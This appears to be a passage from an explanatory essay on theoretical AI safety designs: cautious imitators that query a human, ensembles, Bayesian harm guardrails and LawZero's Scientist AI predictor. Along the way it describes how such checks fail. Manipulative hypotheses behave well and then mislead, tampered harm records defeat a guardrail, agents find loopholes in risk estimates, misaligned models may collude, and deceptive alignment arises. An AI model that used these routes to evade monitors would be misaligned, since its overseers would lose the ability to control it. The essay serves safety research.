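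In this invented example, the system keeps two models and can pay an invoice, ask for details, or divert the money.

| Situation | Model A: pay, ask, divert | Model B: pay, ask, divert | Lowest | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| Mild disagreement | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.2 |
| Model B diverts the money | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

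In the last row, the demonstrator acts and pays the invoice. Model B gave that action a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates the model permanently. A model that differs this clearly from the truth takes one query to eliminate and causes no harm.

Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption. They require only that the true demonstrator belongs to a countable set of models, each with some prior weight, and that it remains available to answer queries. They prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, so the imitator's safety depends on how safe the demonstrator is.

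Their bound on queries only weakly limits a long run of occasional questions. The probability of a query converges to zero "in mean cube", which means that the average of its cube goes to zero, and a steady 10% chance of asking has a cube of only 0.001.

In a toy test, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Its model class held 531,441 possible demonstrators, including the true one by construction, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged 487 queries per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

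### Prior weight and manipulative hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true demonstrator's prior weight, but the developer has to guess that weight. If α is too high, the true model may be excluded, and the guarantee would no longer hold. If α is very low, the imitator has to take many more models into account and queries the demonstrator more often. A common theoretical prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, so a demonstrator that takes 1,000 bits to describe would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

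Cohen and Hutter reply, about their own agent, that the mentor could act alone for a long initial period, and the posterior at the end could serve as the new prior. This would greatly raise the weight of the true hypothesis relative to hypotheses that predicted wrongly during that period. It would not help against a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one during that period and goes wrong only later, because the data from that period are equally likely under both.

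Paul Christiano and others have argued that waiting hypotheses might even outweigh the true one. A very short program could describe a whole universe, some of whose inhabitants want to influence the predictor's users. They would supply accurate predictions to earn trust, then a false one when it would give them that influence. If that program were 20 bits shorter than a direct description of the demonstrator, the prior would favour it by about a million to one. The argument is speculative, because nobody can list the short programs and check what their inhabitants would do.

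A predictor that averaged over its posterior would follow such a hypothesis at the decisive moment. The imitator would ask the demonstrator instead, if the true model is still in its set. So manipulative hypotheses can't make it act badly, but they might make it ask so often that it becomes useless. At most 1/w hypotheses can have a prior weight of w or more. A true model with a weight of one in a million could therefore have up to a million rivals of at least equal weight, and one with a weight of 10⁻³⁰¹ could have up to 10³⁰¹. If each rival departs from the truth at a different moment, the queries could continue for a very long time, and a developer would be tempted to raise α to reduce them.

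Cohen and colleagues mention limiting the hypotheses to fast programs because this makes the imitator computable. The limit should also exclude some of the programs that simulate a universe for every prediction, but it would not exclude a short program that behaves well until a bank account appears in its input.

Although the agent is computable, Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only with very simple model classes, and they hope that approximations will preserve its safety. An obvious approximation is to replace the posterior with a few language models, but separately trained networks never agree exactly. Suppose that at each step, the lowest probabilities any model gives each possible token add up to 0.99. The system then has a 1% chance of stopping to ask at each step, so it will ask about five times in a 500-token answer and finish only 0.7% of such answers without a query. Comparing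 proposed actions instead of tokens would reduce the interruptions, but the developer would then need a way to decide when two actions are the same.

### Five models from one recipe

An ensemble has no prior over hypotheses, so its safety depends on how training produces its members. Suppose each of five models has a 0.3 probability of being misaligned. If these failures are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If a shared training recipe causes the failures, that probability is close to 0.3.

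The rule for combining the models matters too. The table gives the probability that enough members are misaligned to let a harmful action through.

| Rule | Misaligned models needed | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model can block an action | 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 30% |
| Majority vote | 3 of 5 | 16% | 30% |

Letting any one model block an action is much safer when failures are independent, but it causes more false alarms. If each model wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, independently of the others, at least one of the five will block almost 10% of them.

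Even a partly shared cause removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the recipe makes every model misaligned, and that otherwise each model is misaligned independently with probability 0.125. Each model is still misaligned with probability 0.3. The probability that all five are misaligned is 0.20002, and training fifty models would not bring this below 0.2.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for whole safety techniques. If ten safeguards each have a 0.1 probability of failing, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's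 labels share almost all their weaknesses, partly because all three start from ordinary pretraining. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than experiments. If they are right, varying only the post-training method would give a developer less independence than it seems to.

Five misaligned models might still disagree, for example if they had different goals or waited for different opportunities. A developer can't rely on this, because the same training recipe could give them similar goals, and capable models might collude. An ensemble of adapters is even less reliable, because if the pretrained model already has the unwanted goal, every member inherits it.

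### A ceiling on the probability of harm

The imitator needs a person on call. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a posterior could instead supply an automatic guardrail that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though it isn't known which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the correct one, but the highest estimate of harm in the set is always at least as high as the correct theory's estimate.

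Members are not equally plausible, so the calculation has to weight them. Let h be the probability of harm under a theory and p the theory's posterior weight. The true theory's p can fall by bad luck, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never drops below δ times its prior weight π. Since p × h for the true theory can't exceed the largest p × h among all theories, dividing by that minimum weight gives

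true probability of harm ≤ (largest p × h) / (δ × π)

Suppose δ = 0.01, π = 0.001, and a theory with a posterior weight of 0.001 predicts harm with a probability of 0.5. If no other theory has a larger p × h, the bound is 0.0005 / 0.00001 = 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the bound to 10%, every theory that predicts harm with a probability of 0.5 would need a posterior weight of at most two in a million.

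Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can exceed 1 and derive a tighter one using the imitator's selection rule. If α is below δ × π, here 0.00001, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set. The probability of harm is then at most the highest probability predicted by any theory in the set. In the example, this gives 0.5 instead of 50, if no other theory in the set predicts more. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would block the action even if theories holding 99.9% of the posterior gave it zero probability of harm. Averaging over the posterior would give 0.0005, and the guardrail would allow it.

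In a small simulation of this tension, an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 turns, with 1,024 possible theories of how the arms paid. A payout above a set level made the machine explode, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, which kept both deaths and rewards low. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and the agent often died. With intermediate values it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the posterior, but even with that guardrail the agent often died when it allowed more risk per turn. Each theory starts with a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 99% guarantee requires an α below 0.00001, at the end of the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory could let the machine explode in up to 93% of 25-turn episodes if it allowed a 10%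 risk on each turn.

All of this assumes that the true theory has some prior weight, which it did not have in the earlier coin example. The data also have to contain reliable information about harm. One theory might set the harm variable to 1 when harm occurs, and another might set it to 1 when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, the likelihood ratio between these theories is 1, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, a guardrail could then block the initial attempt to tamper. Once tampering has succeeded, the false records fit the second theory better, and the first may quickly lose its weight. This is the same problem as the diamond and the camera, except that the guardrail can act on the first theory's prediction of harm before the tampering happens.

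The paper leaves open how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, which is harder than approximating the posterior. It also leaves open what happens when a neural network estimates the risk and the agent proposing actions has learned to find loopholes in the estimates.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, wants to train a large model to approximate such a posterior directly. Its design, called Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this predictor would be very unlikely to acquire goals of its own.

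The first element is the training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026) describes a process that sorts it into two kinds. Measurements, the outputs of executed code and mathematical proofs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, and when. If a website gives the wrong date for the obscure treaty, the data would contain "this website stated in 2019 that the treaty was signed in 1658". The statement "the treaty was signed in 1658" would be an unobserved variable and one possible explanation for the record. Another possible explanation is a copying error that spread between websites. The predictor would have to weigh these explanations instead of imitating the website.

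The second element is the training signal. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose to be right. To prevent this, the predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward it, update it or choose between saved versions based on the effects of its answers. They may use data later collected on those effects only as ordinary records in a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. Separate code uses these forecasts as a guardrail, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too much compared with withholding it.

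#### What the theorem proves

The central theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Within a band, the loss can't separate a dangerous predictor from a harmless one, just as the likelihood could not separate the two assistants. The theorem states that at any point in training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If C is instead 10¹², the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

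The proof takes a few lines because the theorem's assumptions supply most of what it needs. Bengio and colleagues say that the proof is purely algebraic once a limit on C is assumed, and that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The safety case is therefore an argument that the starting odds are very favourable and that there is no reason for training to worsen them.

The paper uses a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to show why R might be small. Gradually harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence, but the example depends on it entirely, as the ensemble calculation did. If one predictor in a million had a single internal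 feature that lowered all its harm estimates together, R would be at least 10⁻⁶. The paper's appendix notes that such predictors can be much less rare if harmful changes lie in directions where the loss stays flat.

The case for a small C is stronger. Reinforcement learning can favour models that pursue reward, as the experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggested, but this design removes the reward for consequences. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they shared some other property that it selects for. Bengio and colleagues argue that such accidents should be limited, but have not measured them.

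The argument also requires the prior and the dataset to be neutral, and the exact posterior to be safe enough behind the guardrail. The predictor's accuracy depends on further assumptions, for example that the best explanations of what people say usually involve facts about the world. The team has not yet specified an algorithm for relabelling the data. It reports no experiments but proposes a test, in which researchers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. The test could refute a claim that R is small by finding many such predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

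#### Criticisms and replies

A capable predictor might develop an internal goal that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues argue that acting on the goal would require a coordinated pattern of errors, which would be rare in every band and would raise the loss. Their design also requires the predictor to explain its estimates through statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check might miss beliefs the predictor can't put into words, so the problem of latent knowledge is only partly solved.

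Their answer on manipulative hypotheses is less convincing. They write that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If such a model dominated the posterior, they say, the predictor's explanations would reveal it, and the harm estimates would rise because the model predicts harm. But Christiano's manipulative hypotheses would predict no harm from the action that causes it. Suppose one of them has 99% of the posterior and the true theory, which gives harm a probability of 0.9, has 1%. The averaged estimate is 0.009, low enough to pass many guardrails. The tighter bound from 2024 would give 0.9, because it takes the maximum. The predictor's explanations might still expose the hypothesis if someone examined them.

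Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises a different problem. Suppose a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. An answer of 10% may scare them off and come true, while an answer of 90% may attract enough money to come true as well. Since either answer would be accurate, the system needs some other basis for choosing between them, and a capable system could learn to use that choice to steer events. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit, audited rules. Heitzig would remove it by having the system report a set of probabilities fixed in advance by a mathematical rule, instead of a single probability. This would leave the system no choice of what to report, though the founder would get a less definite answer.

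Dung and Mai assessed an earlier version of Scientist AI in 2025. In theory, it had among the fewest weaknesses of the techniques they compared, and they thought that deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, would not make it fail. Their main objection was that they expected systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive not to use them. They also thought that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, however it was trained. Bengio and colleagues answer that the relabelled data contain everything a language model learns from, so in principle training on them need not lose much capability, and that the surrounding code can provide any agency a task needs.

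LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports this only under its assumptions, and a guardrail that withholds answers has its own drawback. The announcement is clearer about the result's limits, calling the work a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that someone builds around the predictor.
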